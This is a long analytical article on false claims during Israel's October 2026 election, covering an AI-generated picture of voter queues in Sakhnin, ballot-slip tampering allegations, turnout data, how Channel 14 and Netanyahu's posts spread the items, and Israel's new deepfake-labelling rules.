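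Turnout figures are much better evidence than pictures of queues, real or fake, and they were available on the day.

### Turnout in Arab and Jewish towns

The Joint List objected partly to these figures. According to Sonara, the alliance acknowledged encouraging signs in Arab towns but said that turnout there was still below that of Jewish voters, especially in settlements and right-wing strongholds. It also worried about the picture's effect on its own supporters, since Arab voters who believe that everyone else has already voted may not bother to vote. EconoTimes describes this concern as central to the complaint. Haberler's *Ortak Liste, Netanyahu'yu yapay zekayla üretilmiş sahte görsel paylaşmakla suçladı* (2026) likewise describes the accusation as one of misleading Arab voters. The Joint List had a point, because the same picture could prompt right-wing Jewish voters to hurry to the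 polls and make Arab voters feel less need to go, though most commentary assumes that its audience was the Jewish right.

Tibi made a similar argument in a video that day. He said that turnout in Arab towns was higher than in the past but well below turnout in Jewish towns, and that Arab voters could still narrow the gap.

The midday figures fit this. Sonara lists six West Bank settlements where turnout was between 40.5% and 44.8% shortly after noon. National turnout did not reach 44.9% until 2 p.m., according to Graham-Harrison. But as Sonara points out, a handful of settlements don't represent Jewish voters in general.

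By 6 p.m. the turnout figures were more mixed. The Jerusalem Post's *Arab voter turnout surges past 2022 figures as haredi strongholds lag behind* (2026) compared turnout at that hour with final turnout at the previous election. Haredi cities have mainly ultra-Orthodox Jewish populations, which tend to vote for Netanyahu's partners.

| City | Population | Final turnout, 2022 | Turnout at 6 p.m., 2026 | Difference (points) |
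|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahat | Arab | 59.5% | 72.2% | +12.7 |
| Umm al-Fahm | Arab | 51.3% | 56.1% | +4.8 |
| Kafr Qasim | Arab | 70.3% | 73.9% | +3.6 |
| Nazareth | Arab | 55.8% | 58.4% | +2.7 |
| Jerusalem | Mixed | 63.4% | 66.7% | +3.3 |
| Bnei Brak | Haredi | 77.3% | 64.3% | −13.0 |
| Elad | Haredi | 85.8% | 71.2% | −14.6 |
| Modi'in Illit | Haredi | 84.5% | 69.8% | −14.7 |

Netanyahu's statement that Arab turnout was higher than usual was therefore true, at least in these four cities. All of them had passed their 2022 totals with four hours of voting left, Rahat by a wide margin.

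The table supports his other statement, that right-wing turnout was low, much less than the headline suggests. Almost any city will be behind its previous final turnout at 6 p.m., because people are still voting. National turnout rose from 44.9% at 2 p.m. to 77.9% at the end of voting, or about four points an hour. At that pace, all three Haredi cities would have gained about 16 points between 6 p.m. and 10 p.m. and ended slightly above their 2022 levels. This is only a rough check, because people there may vote at different times from other Israelis, but the 6 p.m. figures are not evidence that right-wing turnout collapsed.

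The final national result gives a rough estimate of Arab turnout. The two Arab-led lists won 19 seats at about 45,000 votes per seat, or around 855,000 votes. Roughly a sixth of the 7.3 million eligible voters, about 1.2 million people, are Arab citizens. If all the lists' votes came from them, around 70% of eligible Arab citizens voted for one of the two lists. Some Jewish citizens also voted for the lists, so the actual share is slightly lower, but total Arab turnout is higher than that share because it includes Arab citizens who voted for other parties.

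This estimate puts Arab turnout at about 70% or somewhat higher, more than Arab localities reached in any of the four elections between 2019 and 2021. If it was 70%, turnout among everyone else must have been about 79.5% to produce the national figure, a gap of nearly ten points, and the gap was smaller if Arab turnout was higher.

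## Were ballot slips spoiled or tampered with?

Netanyahu shared another Channel 14 report on election day, which claimed that somebody was spoiling right-wing parties' ballot slips. Some voters almost certainly found damaged slips in the booth, or no slips at all for the party they wanted. But the parties that complained in the morning were mostly Netanyahu's rivals, and nobody has produced good evidence of a campaign against either side. There is no sign in the count that many votes were lost because of damaged slips.

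### The morning of 27 October

Around midday on 26 October, the day before the election, the newspaper Maariv published an article on mistakes that can invalidate a vote, under a headline in which Netanyahu warned of an "ugly trick". Its readers had a reason to inspect their ballot slips when they voted.

Three parties complained to the Central Elections Committee within hours after voting began, according to Jaffa's *Three parties file complaints with Israeli election authorities over alleged ballot tampering* (2026). They were Eisenkot's Yashar, Liberman's Yisrael Beytenu, and People of Israel (Amcha Yisrael in Hebrew), a right-wing list led by former general Ofer Winter.

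Yashar made the broadest accusation, alleging that its slips had been stolen and deliberately damaged. It also reported very long queues in places where it expected to do well, and suggested that somebody might have blocked access routes to reduce turnout. A spokesperson said the number of incidents pointed to "a systematic and deliberate attempt to sabotage the democratic process".

Yisrael Beytenu complained about a single envelope, which one of its voters reported receiving partly opened and with a Likud slip already inside. The party said election staff had entered this in the official record, which, if true, makes it the best documented of the morning's complaints. An envelope with slips for two different lists counts for neither, so a voter who added a slip without looking would have cast an invalid vote. But there are also innocent explanations, such as an earlier voter changing their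 mind and leaving the envelope behind.

People of Israel said that its slips, which carry a single letter, were missing from some booths and that somebody had turned them over in others so that they looked blank. It also said that a voter had tried to take all of its slips from one polling station.

The Yeshiva World's *BALLOT TAMPERING ALLEGATIONS* (2026) reports allegations involving two more party lists. The Reservists and Economic Party, led by Yoaz Hendel and Yaron Zelekha, complained of missing slips and slips with ink on them, and Hendel blamed Likud. Slips for the Haredi Public, a small ultra-Orthodox list, were reportedly missing from a polling station in Bnei Brak.

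None of these five lists belonged to Netanyahu's bloc. Yashar and Yisrael Beytenu were in the opposition bloc, and *Over 300,000 votes ‘wasted’ in Israel's election* (Haas, 2026) describes the Reservists as a centrist party that might have joined that bloc. People of Israel was on the right, but Netanyahu had campaigned aggressively against Winter, presumably because he feared the list would take votes from his bloc and then miss the threshold.

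Channel 14 reported instead that the slips of right-wing parties were at risk. It showed a photograph of a crumpled slip and called on the public to check that their slips were in order, and Netanyahu shared the report with his followers. The report had some basis if the channel meant People of Israel, but most viewers would have taken "right-wing parties" to mean Likud and its allies.

Kahan doesn't give a time for Netanyahu's post. He writes that the Central Elections Committee responded quickly, which suggests the post appeared before 12:24 p.m., when Ettinger reported the committee's denial. But the denial referred to claims about various parties around the country, so the committee may equally have been answering Yashar and the other complainants.

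The committee said that "as of now" it had no indications of systematic spoiling and that it was dealing immediately with every isolated case reported to it. It also asked people to follow only its official channels. Ettinger's headline left out the word "systematic", so anyone who read only the headline would have thought there was no sign of spoiling at all.

Kahan also made the denial stronger the next day by attributing it to a comprehensive check. Ettinger's report doesn't mention one, and it is hard to see how the committee could have checked more than 12,000 polling stations by lunchtime. The committee's statement is better read as an interim report from people who were receiving complaints and had not yet seen a pattern in them.

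At 3:42 p.m., Israel National News' *Elections Committee clarifies* (2026) advised voters who found a damaged slip to ask the polling clerk for a proper one. If a party's slips were missing, voters could write the party's letters on a white slip, in blue ink only.

### Damaged and missing slips

People who argued about tampering that day often conflated three claims: that some slips were damaged or missing, that someone was systematically targeting one side, and that voters lost their votes as a result. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

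Some slips were very likely damaged or missing. Five competing lists reported problems, and some reports, such as the one about missing slips in Bnei Brak, were specific enough for officials to check. The committee's advice to voters also suggests that it expected some of them to have the same problem.

A few defects are inevitable when so many slips are printed. The Haredi news site Kikar HaShabbat reported that the committee was printing 450 million slips for the election, or 11.5 million for each list. If only one slip in a million had a visible printing fault, there would be 450 faulty slips around the country, enough for a television channel to show photographs of them all day.

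The same figures suggest that the country was not short of slips. Each list had 11.5 million slips for roughly 7.3 million eligible voters, or more than one and a half per voter. Spread evenly over the regular polling stations, that is about 950 slips per list at each station, while the average station took in fewer than 450 votes. If a party's slips were missing from a tray, the problem was therefore most likely local.

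The photograph of the crumpled slip is weak evidence of tampering. Anyone could have crumpled the slip, including the photographer. Even if a voter found it that way in a booth, another voter could have creased it by accident, or it could have been creased in a tight stack.

### Was somebody targeting one side?

Yashar argued from the number of incidents. This is a reasonable thing to worry about, but the number of reports depends heavily on how many people are looking. Netanyahu's post asked the public to look. About 1.2 million people voted for Likud. If all of them had inspected their slips, and one slip in 10,000 had a crease or a smudge, they would have found about 120 damaged Likud slips without anybody having tampered with anything. (The rate is invented, but almost any realistic rate gives a number that would sound alarming on television.)

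The way voters report missing slips would also lead each party to think it was the victim. A Yashar voter who can't find a Yashar slip notices at once and tells Yashar, but probably won't notice that the Likud stack is missing and has no reason to report it to Likud. Even if accidents and petty vandalism hit all the lists at random, every party headquarters would receive many reports about its own slips and hardly any about its opponents', which would look to its staff like a campaign against it.

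The accusations also pointed in opposite directions, with Hendel blaming Likud and Channel 14 saying that the right's slips were the ones being spoiled. Both could be true if there were two campaigns at once, but scattered incidents are a simpler explanation. Some of the incidents may well have been deliberate, but a few hundred angry people could damage a lot of slips without anyone organising them.

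The morning's reports contain none of the stronger evidence that would suggest a tampering campaign, such as the same pen mark on one party's slips in dozens of towns, a leaked message telling activists what to do, or a far higher rate of complaints for one list than for others of its size. The closest is People of Israel's account of a voter trying to remove its slips, which concerns one person at one polling station.

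Yashar's conduct later in the day is hard to reconcile with its accusation. That morning it had complained of extremely long queues and an attempt to steal the election. In the evening Likud asked for longer voting hours because of the queues, and the committee's presidium refused. According to Baruch's Hebrew report for Arutz Sheva, Yashar opposed the request on the grounds that nothing exceptional had happened to justify it, and said that Likud wanted to prepare the ground for claims against the integrity of the election. Yashar could have believed there was sabotage and still opposed longer hours, but a party with strong evidence of a national campaign against its voters would be unlikely to have said that nothing exceptional had happened.

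Israel National News' *Election results upheld after unprecedented review* (2026) reports that the Central Elections Committee received 2,452 inquiries from parties concerning 1,350 polling stations, and 1,239 complaints from the public concerning 750. These covered all kinds of problems, so fewer must have concerned ballot slips. After the vote, the committee also ran statistical tests for unusual voting patterns and took random samples. It found no evidence of irregularities that compromised the integrity of the election or changed its outcome.

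This is much stronger evidence than the midday statement, though it is incomplete. Officials who reopen the material from a polling station can examine the slips that voters put in their envelopes, but not those that somebody took out of the tray at 9 a.m. and put back or flushed down a toilet.

### How officials count a damaged slip

A spoiled slip does not necessarily mean a disqualified vote. On the evening of 27 October, before the count began, the committee's presidium issued guidance to the polling-station committees. The aim, as quoted in *Central Elections Committee* (Baruch, 2026), was "to allow the voter's ballot to be included in the results" and to disqualify it only if there was no way to accept it.

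The guidance mostly told vote counters how to apply an existing principle, that a mark invalidates a slip only in some cases. Maariv called the guidance new, but The Yeshiva World had already explained the principle earlier in the day.

Vote counters first have to establish which list the voter chose. A tiny hole, dirt, or a scribble that the voter evidently did not make need not invalidate the slip. A printing fault or a small difference from the approved sample does not invalidate it either, as long as the list is clear.

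The other test protects the secrecy of the vote. A slip that could reveal who cast it is invalid, even if the choice of party is clear. Otherwise, someone could pay a voter to choose a certain party and draw a small star in the corner of the slip, and an accomplice watching the count could look for the star to confirm that the voter did as promised. The English version of Baruch's article leaves out this exception, which makes the rule sound more generous than it is.

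A damaged slip can look exactly like a signal of this kind. Under the guidance, the polling-station committee tells them apart by keeping the doubtful slip until the end of the count. If a second slip turns up with the same defect, the committee counts both; otherwise, it disqualifies the slip.

In a hypothetical case, someone goes behind the screen at a polling station and draws a short pen stroke in the corner of the top five Yashar slips. Two of the next five Yashar voters notice the stroke and ask for clean slips, while the other three seal the marked slips in their envelopes. That night, the polling-station committee finds one of the marked slips. The letters are readable, but the members can't tell whether the voter made the mark, so they put the slip aside. They later find two more with the same stroke. The committee then counts all three for Yashar and records its decision in the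 protocol, so the party loses no votes.

If four of the five voters had asked for clean slips, the result would have been different. The fifth voter's slip would be the only one with a stroke, and the committee would have to disqualify it unless it was evident that the voter had not made the mark. A vandal who marks a whole stack in the same way therefore does less damage than one who marks a single slip, or who draws something different on each. (The rule has a hole on the other side as well. A vote-buyer who gives two people the same sign can find both slips at the count, and both votes stand.)

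The crumpled slip in Channel 14's photograph would probably have counted. Its creases would not hide which party it was for, and many slips must come out of their envelopes creased. Viewers who thought the photograph showed a lost vote were misled about which slips count, whatever had happened to this one.

### How many votes were lost?

The number of disqualified votes fell from 2022, although almost a million more people voted. It should have risen if people had been spoiling slips on a large scale and voters had been using them without noticing.

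| Election | Votes cast | Disqualified votes | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.44 million | about 26,300 | 0.59% |
| 2022 | 4.79 million | about 29,900 | 0.62% |
| 2026 | 5.72 million | 25,887 | 0.45% |

Press figures give a rough check on the number of disqualified votes in 2022. Maariv's *447 אלף קולות לא הפכו למנדטים* reports that 447,000 votes did not turn into seats. Haas puts the votes for lists below the threshold at a little over 417,000, which leaves about 30,000 disqualified votes.

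At the 2022 rate, officials would have disqualified roughly 35,600 votes in 2026, almost 10,000 more than they did. The evening guidance may explain part of the fall, if it led polling-station committees to accept slips they would once have rejected. So the figures don't rule out more damaged slips than usual, but they make it unlikely that damaged slips led to an unusually high number of lost votes.

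Some of the 25,887 votes came from people who deliberately put a blank slip in the envelope, so not all were the result of damage. Haas, who gives a slightly later figure of 25,983, notes that the total also includes a few votes for Benny Gantz's Blue and White and for another party, both of which had withdrawn in the final week.

The share of votes disqualified was slightly lower at regular polling stations, where most people vote, than elsewhere. According to a ynet news flash on 29 October, officials had found 22,957 disqualified votes after counting 98.6% of these stations and none of the double envelopes. That is about 0.44%, or two votes per polling station. The rate was about 0.56% among the votes counted later, most of which were in double envelopes. A few stations could still have had twenty disqualified votes each, which is a reason to check individual protocols as well as the total.

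Disqualified votes could not have given either bloc a majority. Netanyahu's bloc was eight seats short, and even if every disqualified vote had belonged to it, it would have gained less than one average seat. At most, the last seat to be allotted could have changed hands.

The small lists had more at stake, since a party that misses the threshold wins no seats. Of those that missed it, the Reservists came closest, with 154,950 votes, about 30,000 too few. All 25,887 disqualified votes would have brought them to about 180,800, still short of the threshold, which would have risen to about 185,800. People of Israel, with 95,663 votes, was much further below it.

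Missing slips are harder to measure because they don't always lead to a disqualified vote. A voter who can't find the right slip may not know about the white ones, or may not want to ask for a particular party's slip in front of the officials. Some will vote for another party instead, and those votes will look normal in the count.

Small parties are probably more exposed to the problem of missing slips. At an average polling station, about 90 people voted for Likud, or one every ten minutes, so somebody would soon notice an empty compartment. The Reservists averaged about 12 voters per station, fewer than one an hour, so their slips could be missing for most of a morning before anybody complained.

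But the party's low number of voters at each station also limits the harm. To lose 30,000 votes at 12 per station, the Reservists would have needed their slips to be missing all day at about 2,500 polling stations, a fifth of the total, and none of their supporters there could have asked for a replacement or used a white slip. The complaints that the committee received from parties and the public, covering all parties and all kinds of problems, concerned at most 2,100 stations.

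## How did the false items spread, and who amplified them?

The queue picture and the slip report both went from Channel 14 to Netanyahu's account on X. Coalition politicians and media figures then shared the picture. The cash-truck and Tarif stories came from anonymous accounts, which probably reached far fewer people. Accounts linked to Iran were also active, but Netanyahu's own posts drew most of the views that FakeReporter counted. The biggest gap in what is known is who made the picture.

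### From Channel 14 to Netanyahu and back

Channel 14 is the earliest known publisher of the Sakhnin picture. Netanyahu shared its report, and according to Kahan, Almog Cohen and Yinon Magal were among those who amplified his post. Cohen is a coalition lawmaker who entered the Knesset in 2022 with Ben-Gvir's party. Magal, a former lawmaker, presents the Channel 14 talk show *The Patriots*.

The picture had gone from Channel 14 to the prime minister and back to one of the channel's presenters. Somebody who saw the channel's report, then Netanyahu's post and then Magal's could easily think that three sources had confirmed the crowd, when all three relied on the same picture. Netanyahu could point to a television report, and Cohen could point to the prime minister. Magal had the weakest excuse, because he could have asked his colleagues where the picture came from.

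In a post that Kahan reproduces, Netanyahu also called the situation an emergency, told his followers to vote for Likud immediately and urged them to get as many others as they could to vote. Followers who took this seriously had a reason to forward his warnings to friends and family, most likely on WhatsApp. It is unknown whether people in private groups also forwarded the accusation that the picture was fake.

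Middle East Monitor published that claim at 4:47 p.m., so anyone who shared the picture later in the day could have found the accusation with a quick search. It is unclear whether Cohen and Magal shared the post before or after that, which affects how much blame they deserve.

The slip report also went from Channel 14 to Netanyahu, but it is unclear who passed it on after him. The report included a request that people check their own slips, so a viewer who found a crease could create new material by photographing it and sending it to the channel, a party or a family group.

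| Step | Queue picture | Slip report | Cash-truck story | Tarif story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Earliest known publisher | Channel 14 | Channel 14 | "Israel News Without Censorship" (Telegram) | Unknown; "Meluchadim News" (X) revived it |
| Biggest known amplifier | Netanyahu | Netanyahu | None known | None known |
| Others who passed it on | Cohen, Magal and others | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
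| Spread in private groups | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Who made the picture?

Somebody at Channel 14 may have generated the picture to illustrate a story about crowding, in which case that person knew it was fake. Alternatively, a party activist or a viewer may have sent it in as a real photograph, or an editor may have found it online, and the channel may simply have failed to check it.

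Kahan's wording suggests that the picture came with Channel 14's report, but this is weak evidence, and Netanyahu's staff could conceivably have added the picture. The channel could settle most of the question by disclosing where it got the file.

The channel had made a similar mistake before. During a war with Iran, it aired a video of crowds in Tehran who appeared to be chanting "Bibi joon", roughly "dear Bibi", in support of Netanyahu. FakeReporter later said the chant was AI-generated, according to The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper. Carelessness is therefore a plausible explanation for the Sakhnin picture too, but anyone who wanted to plant a fake crowd also had reason to think the channel might air it. Party workers did send the channel material from polling stations, including the Rahat clip that Zommer traced.

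Netanyahu regularly posted AI-generated images on his own accounts. Two days before the vote, he posted an image on Instagram of a nuclear explosion in Tel Aviv as a warning about Iran. The Jerusalem Post reported that Golan and Eisenkot accused him of using fear as a campaign tactic. *Inside the world's first 'AI election'* (Kennedy, 2026) called his X feed "a perfect example" of politicians using AI to influence voters, and described a clip in which synthetic versions of Netanyahu and Donald Trump sit laughing uncontrollably.

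This is weak evidence. Everyone in Israel knew that nobody had bombed Tel Aviv, so the Instagram picture could frighten people but could hardly convince them that it showed a real attack. The people running Netanyahu's accounts clearly had access to image generators, but by October 2026 so did almost anyone with a phone.

### The anonymous channels

"Israel News Without Censorship" sent the cash-truck story to its 123,000 Telegram followers, and "Meluchadim News" revived the Tarif story on X. No politician or broadcaster is known to have shared either story. If every follower of the Telegram channel had seen the truck story once, it would have had about 6% as many views as Netanyahu's queue post, though forwarding could have raised that figure.

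Readers also had much less information for deciding whether to trust these accounts. They know who Netanyahu is and what he wants, but party activists, somebody earning money from advertising, or a foreign government could be running an anonymous channel, and the posts might look the same in each case. An account called "Meluchadim News" sounds close to Likud, but the name doesn't show that the party is involved.

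The Telegram channel's name, with its promise of news "without censorship," also helps its owners if no other outlet reports the truck story. Followers can take the lack of coverage as confirmation that the press is hiding something, while a reader of an ordinary news site might conclude that journalists looked into the story and found nothing.

An anonymous channel is easier to abandon than a television station because its owner can delete it and start another under a new name. But gathering 123,000 followers takes time, so even an anonymous owner has something to lose if followers leave. Repeated false stories may not drive followers away if they came for that kind of story.

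The two routes may have started the same way. If an editor at Channel 14 found the Sakhnin picture on social media, the picture also began with an unknown account, but a broadcaster and then a prime minister picked it up.

### The stolen-election claim before election day

Netanyahu had presented high Arab turnout as a reason for right-wing voters to hurry to the polls. According to FakeReporter, by 28 October some of his supporters were calling that turnout "illogical" and blaming it on forgery, bribery or foreign interference, a claim his son Yair did a lot to spread.

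Shuki Taussig, writing in the media watchdog The Seventh Eye on election day, argued that Channel 14 had prepared its audience for such claims. In *נתניהו מביא לשיא את הקמפיין השקרי על "גניבת הבחירות"* (2026) ("Netanyahu brings the false 'stolen election' campaign to its peak"), he wrote that the channel accused political rivals, shifted blame onto others and undermined trust in the Central Elections Committee and its chair, Sohlberg.

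The attacks on the committee matter most for election day because the committee had to answer the claims about spoiled slips. Viewers who already believed it was biased had no reason to accept its denial and could treat the denial as part of the plot. Weeks of suggesting that the committee is corrupt can create this distrust without any fake pictures.

Taussig's article appeared at 3:10 p.m., almost seven hours before voting ended and a day before Likud claimed that the Arab parties had stolen the election. He therefore couldn't have shaped his account of the channel's broadcasts to fit that claim. The theme had also appeared in Likud's campaign material at least two weeks earlier, since The Seventh Eye describes two television journalists critiquing it on 13 October.

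The organisation had expected something like this since the spring. The Seventh Eye's *The False Narratives Playbook* (2026) set out the propaganda themes it thought would dominate the campaign, so that people who had seen them debunked in advance might be harder to fool. One was "election theft", meaning early attacks on the voting system that would let a camp call the election rigged if it lost. Another was the claim that polling stations in Arab areas are especially prone to fraud.

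This was a good prediction, but anyone who remembered 2019 could have made it. *Netanyahu alleges ‘rampant’ Arab voter fraud scandal, but his claim is unfounded* (Magid, 2019) reported that Netanyahu had said much the same less than 36 hours before the September 2019 election. He claimed that others were "stealing" the vote through fraud in Arab areas and that law enforcement was not investigating properly. An official told Magid that Likud's representatives had faced threats, but that those cases did not amount to voter fraud.

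### How much of this came from Channel 14?

Channel 14 has a large audience. Conspiracy Watch, an organisation that monitors conspiracy theories, calls it one of the country's most influential broadcasters in a very critical profile, *Channel 14*. Persico's summer count for The Seventh Eye (2026) covered broadcasts between 5 and 11 p.m. on Channel 14 and its competitors i24, the public broadcaster Kan 11 and the commercial Channels 12 and 13.

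The organisation used Subtext, its own system combining AI and human analysis, to look for 11 narratives from the playbook. It rated each instance on a four-level severity scale, from low to extreme. It found hundreds of severe instances, split almost equally between June and July, but the study gives no exact total. Channel 14 accounted for more than half, followed by i24, Kan 11, Channel 13 and Channel 12.

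The study covered the same hours on each of the five channels, so Channel 14 had a fifth of the airtime, but it had more than half of the instances. Its rate was therefore more than four times the average of the other four. If there were 600 instances in all (an invented total) and 330 were on Channel 14, a viewer would have seen about one an hour there and one every five or six hours on an average competitor.

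That comparison is somewhat unfair to Channel 14, because Channels 12 and 13 fill much of the evening with entertainment shows, which are unlikely to include attacks on the Central Elections Committee. Counting instances per hour of political talk would narrow the gap, though it is hard to know by how much.

The choice of narratives also affects the result. Some are conspiracy theories, such as the claim that judges, the army and the media secretly work together against Netanyahu. Others are closer to opinions that The Seventh Eye considers illegitimate, such as the view that a court should cancel or delay his trial. Most of the narratives are arguments his supporters make, so a channel that favours him will score high. The Seventh Eye also openly opposes Channel 14, which it calls a propaganda channel and not a journalistic outlet. The study is good evidence that Channel 14 broadcast far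 more of these messages than other channels did, but it can't establish the channel's share of all political falsehoods on Israeli television.

The other channels also had instances, and Kan 11 had more than either commercial channel. Channels 11 and 12 aired their harshest material on the main news broadcast. On Kan, the Likud lawmaker Tally Gotliv repeated a false story about a betrayal from within on 7 October, calling it a "mutiny" and a "coup". A speaker on Channel 12's news claimed that Ayman Odeh, an Arab politician, thought it permissible to kill Israeli soldiers that day.

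Guests made many of these statements, and the study's published account doesn't explain whether a statement still counts if the presenter immediately corrects it. This matters because challenging a conspiracy theorist throughout an interview is quite different from applauding.

Taussig's *תעמולה שקרית ופסולה* (2026) ("False and illegitimate propaganda"), a follow-up published a week before the vote, found hundreds more instances in September. Channel 14 again accounted for more than half. The study also found attacks on the legitimacy of the opposition and the Arab parties on Channels 11, 12 and 13, so the pattern from the two summer months continued into September.

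The summer study found the narrative about fraud at Arab polling stations only on i24, which fits less well with the idea that Channel 14 was preparing its viewers for the stolen-election claim. Zvi Sukkot, a lawmaker from the Religious Zionist Party, said on i24 on 22 June that such fraud had gone on for many years and that cameras had drastically reduced it. The Seventh Eye replies that past investigations found no special pattern of fraud in Arab areas.

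The broader "election theft" narrative appeared on all five channels but was not among the leading narratives. Channel 14 may have begun promoting it heavily only later in the campaign. It may also have prepared viewers indirectly in the summer, since people who have heard for months that Arab politicians are enemies of the state and that officials conspire against Netanyahu are already close to believing that both groups would steal an election.

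### The accounts linked to Iran

Kahan's article describes suspected Iranian interference and an online network linked to Iran. Both phrases are cautious, and it is unclear what evidence FakeReporter had for the link.

Outsiders find it hard to prove that a government runs an account. Researchers can see what it posted and when, its mistakes in Hebrew, and which other accounts published the same material. They usually can't see the phone number or internet address behind it, though the platform can, and an intelligence service may know more. Some of the public clues are weak in this case. Posting times, for example, would hardly help to distinguish a user in Iran from one in Israel, because Tehran was only an hour and a half ahead of Israel on election day.

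Foreign networks have also become harder to identify. Ynetnews reported that in 2025 FakeReporter warned every member of the Knesset that these networks no longer looked like the "primitive bots" of earlier elections, and that AI was helping hostile states run accounts that seemed authentic. FakeReporter has a lot of experience with such networks, and Iran has an obvious interest in Israeli politics, so the attribution to Iran is plausible. It is still weaker than the finding that the Sakhnin picture was fake, which the BBC also reached.

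The Iran-linked accounts probably drew only a small share of the views FakeReporter counted on election day, since Netanyahu's two posts drew most of them. But a single day's views are a poor measure of a foreign operation, because an account that spends a year gaining followers may have most of its influence before election day.

A foreign account can also reach many people without many followers. The suspected Iranian account "Daniel Omer" did this in the summer with its post about the Ceausescus, which showed Netanyahu and his wife surrounded by menacing soldiers. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Netanyahu's supporters circulated it widely. Most of them presumably believed an angry Israeli had written it.

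In that case, domestic and foreign accounts both spread the same post, so it makes little sense to ask which of them was responsible. There is no evidence that the Sakhnin picture came from abroad, but nobody can rule that out while its maker is unknown. It became the most viewed item of the day because Netanyahu shared it.

### Coordination or repetition?

Kahan calls the scare campaign about Arab turnout orchestrated. This is almost certainly true in the weak sense that parties agree on their messages and ask friendly politicians and journalists to repeat them. There is no good evidence that people at Likud and Channel 14 planned together to publish a picture they knew was fake, which would be a far more serious accusation.

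Channel 14 would have had plenty of opportunity to amplify the false items. The Seventh Eye reported that Yaakov Bardugo, who presents the channel's programme *Seven*, is Netanyahu's political adviser. *Seven* ranked as the channel's worst programme in The Seventh Eye's June ratings. Maariv reported that Netanyahu received applause in the studio when he appeared on *The Patriots* before the election.

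But this closeness also makes instructions less necessary. A presenter who talks to Netanyahu's circle every week knows which stories they will like, and Netanyahu's staff know where to look for them. Channel 14 could publish a report about crowding and Netanyahu could share it minutes later without any coordination.

The turnout figures could also explain why many posts were similar. Politicians, presenters and ordinary supporters learned at the same moment, with each official update, that Arab turnout was high, and many would have responded with Netanyahu's old slogan. Dozens of accounts posting identical text within a few minutes would be better evidence that somebody directed them. The strongest evidence would be that a campaign worker had the Sakhnin picture before Channel 14 published it.

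The closest thing to evidence that anyone directed the spread concerns a different allegation. In November, Channel 12's investigative programme *Uvda* reported that a former employee of the Prime Minister's Office had passed on incriminating information about Ra'am activists. Eichner reported on 15 November that Netanyahu's office had confirmed part of the story. The office said that information about a crime had reached Ido Norden, the prime minister's chief of staff, and that he had put the person in touch with the police, as any law-abiding citizen should. It called claims of any further involvement false and libellous, and said Norden had never spoken to police intelligence officers or others involved in the investigation.

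If the office's version is right, Norden did nothing wrong. But if *Uvda* is right that he did more, Netanyahu's staff helped create part of the stolen-election claim, which makes it somewhat more plausible that they planned other parts too. Neither version is direct evidence about the queue picture or the crumpled slip.

It is unclear whether Netanyahu, Cohen or Magal deleted or explained their posts about the picture, or whether Channel 14 issued a correction. The channel could fairly have used the picture to illustrate the long queues in many Arab towns if it had labelled it as an illustration, but the picture purported to show a real polling station in Sakhnin. Netanyahu could easily have replaced it with a genuine photograph, such as the Reuters one from Taibe, and left the rest of his message as it was.

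## What rules applied, and what did officials, fact-checkers and platforms do?

By October 2026, anyone who published a realistic AI-generated campaign picture in Israel had to label it, and Sohlberg could order a party to delete one that misled voters. The Sakhnin picture appears to have had no label. It is unclear whether anybody asked Sohlberg to act against it, and there is no known order to remove it. The police, fact-checkers and platforms had prepared mostly for disinformation from fake accounts and covert networks, but the most viewed false item of the day was on the prime minister's own account.

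### The law and the labelling rules

The Elections (Propaganda Methods) Law dates from 1959, before Israel had a television service. Section 13 prohibits unfair interference in election campaigning, and section 2A bars parties from using public bodies' money or property in their propaganda. The Knesset Elections Law separately forbids certain ways of influencing voters, including curses, boycotts and amulets. In *Israel's first AI-era elections will put democracy to the test*, Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, a law and technology expert at the Israel Democracy Institute, asked what the 2026 equivalents of curses and amulets were. She complained that nobody had defined what interfering with an election means online.

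Lawmakers partly answered her in the summer. On 21 June the Israel Democracy Institute sent the Knesset's constitution committee an opinion on a bill for the coming election that would, in part, regulate digital tools in propaganda. The new section 2A2 of the 1959 law probably came from that bill. The section requires publishers to disclose AI-generated and digitally manipulated campaign material, and on 26 July Sohlberg issued detailed rules on how to do it.

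Under the rules described in *Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026), a publisher can use a written notice or one of two standard symbols to disclose digitally made or altered material. One symbol is for material made entirely or mostly by digital means, and the other is for significantly altered real material. A written notice must be in the same language as the content, in a clear font and a contrasting colour. On a picture, the letters must be at least 5% of the picture's height or 10 points, whichever is larger. A video must show the notice throughout, and an audio clip must include it at the beginning and the end.

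The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION RULES* (2026) explains that AI-generated material needs a label only when it shows a person, place, event, document or object in a way that could make viewers think it is authentic. A cartoon of a politician as a dragon is exempt, however much AI was used to make it. The rules cover material first published on or after 26 July.

A publisher who follows the format is presumed to have met the duty to disclose. But Ravia and Hammer note that the rules add to other legal requirements, so a correctly labelled picture can still be illegal.

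### Where Sohlberg drew the line

Before the law changed, Likud's official accounts posted a fabricated image of Bennett and Lapid beside a photograph of Arab party politicians. It spread to WhatsApp and Telegram groups within minutes. Bennett's campaign complained to the police, and Lapid's wrote to the committee's chairman. The Israel Democracy Institute's *The Fabricated Bennett/Lapid Image and the New Age of Election Propaganda* called both steps largely symbolic, because the chairman had so far avoided the subject for lack of up-to-date legislation. The outcome of both complaints is unclear.

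The Institute doubted that the Knesset could still pass a labelling law, but it did. The Institute wanted the chairman to treat any AI-generated depiction of a political rival as unfair interference under section 13. Sohlberg soon applied the same prohibition more narrowly.

Sohlberg's first major ruling on AI came on 26 July, the same day as the labelling rules. It concerned a video from Smotrich's Religious Zionist Party in which a figure resembling Eisenkot shakes hands with Mahmoud Abbas, the chairman of the Palestinian Authority, before Mansour Abbas joins them. Eisenkot's party had petitioned to have it removed, according to a summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Video Sparks Election Misinformation Dispute in Israel*. Although a caption disclosed the use of AI, Sohlberg ordered Smotrich to delete the video, according to Israel National News' *Precedential ruling against AI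 election ads* (2026). He found that it showed meetings and political ties that had never existed, and that viewers could believe they were real. The caption was not enough, because Facebook's layout means that users won't always notice one.

This is a sensible way to treat labels, since a caption that most people scroll past does little good. But under the ruling, campaigns that follow the rules for disclosing AI can't be sure that a label is enough.

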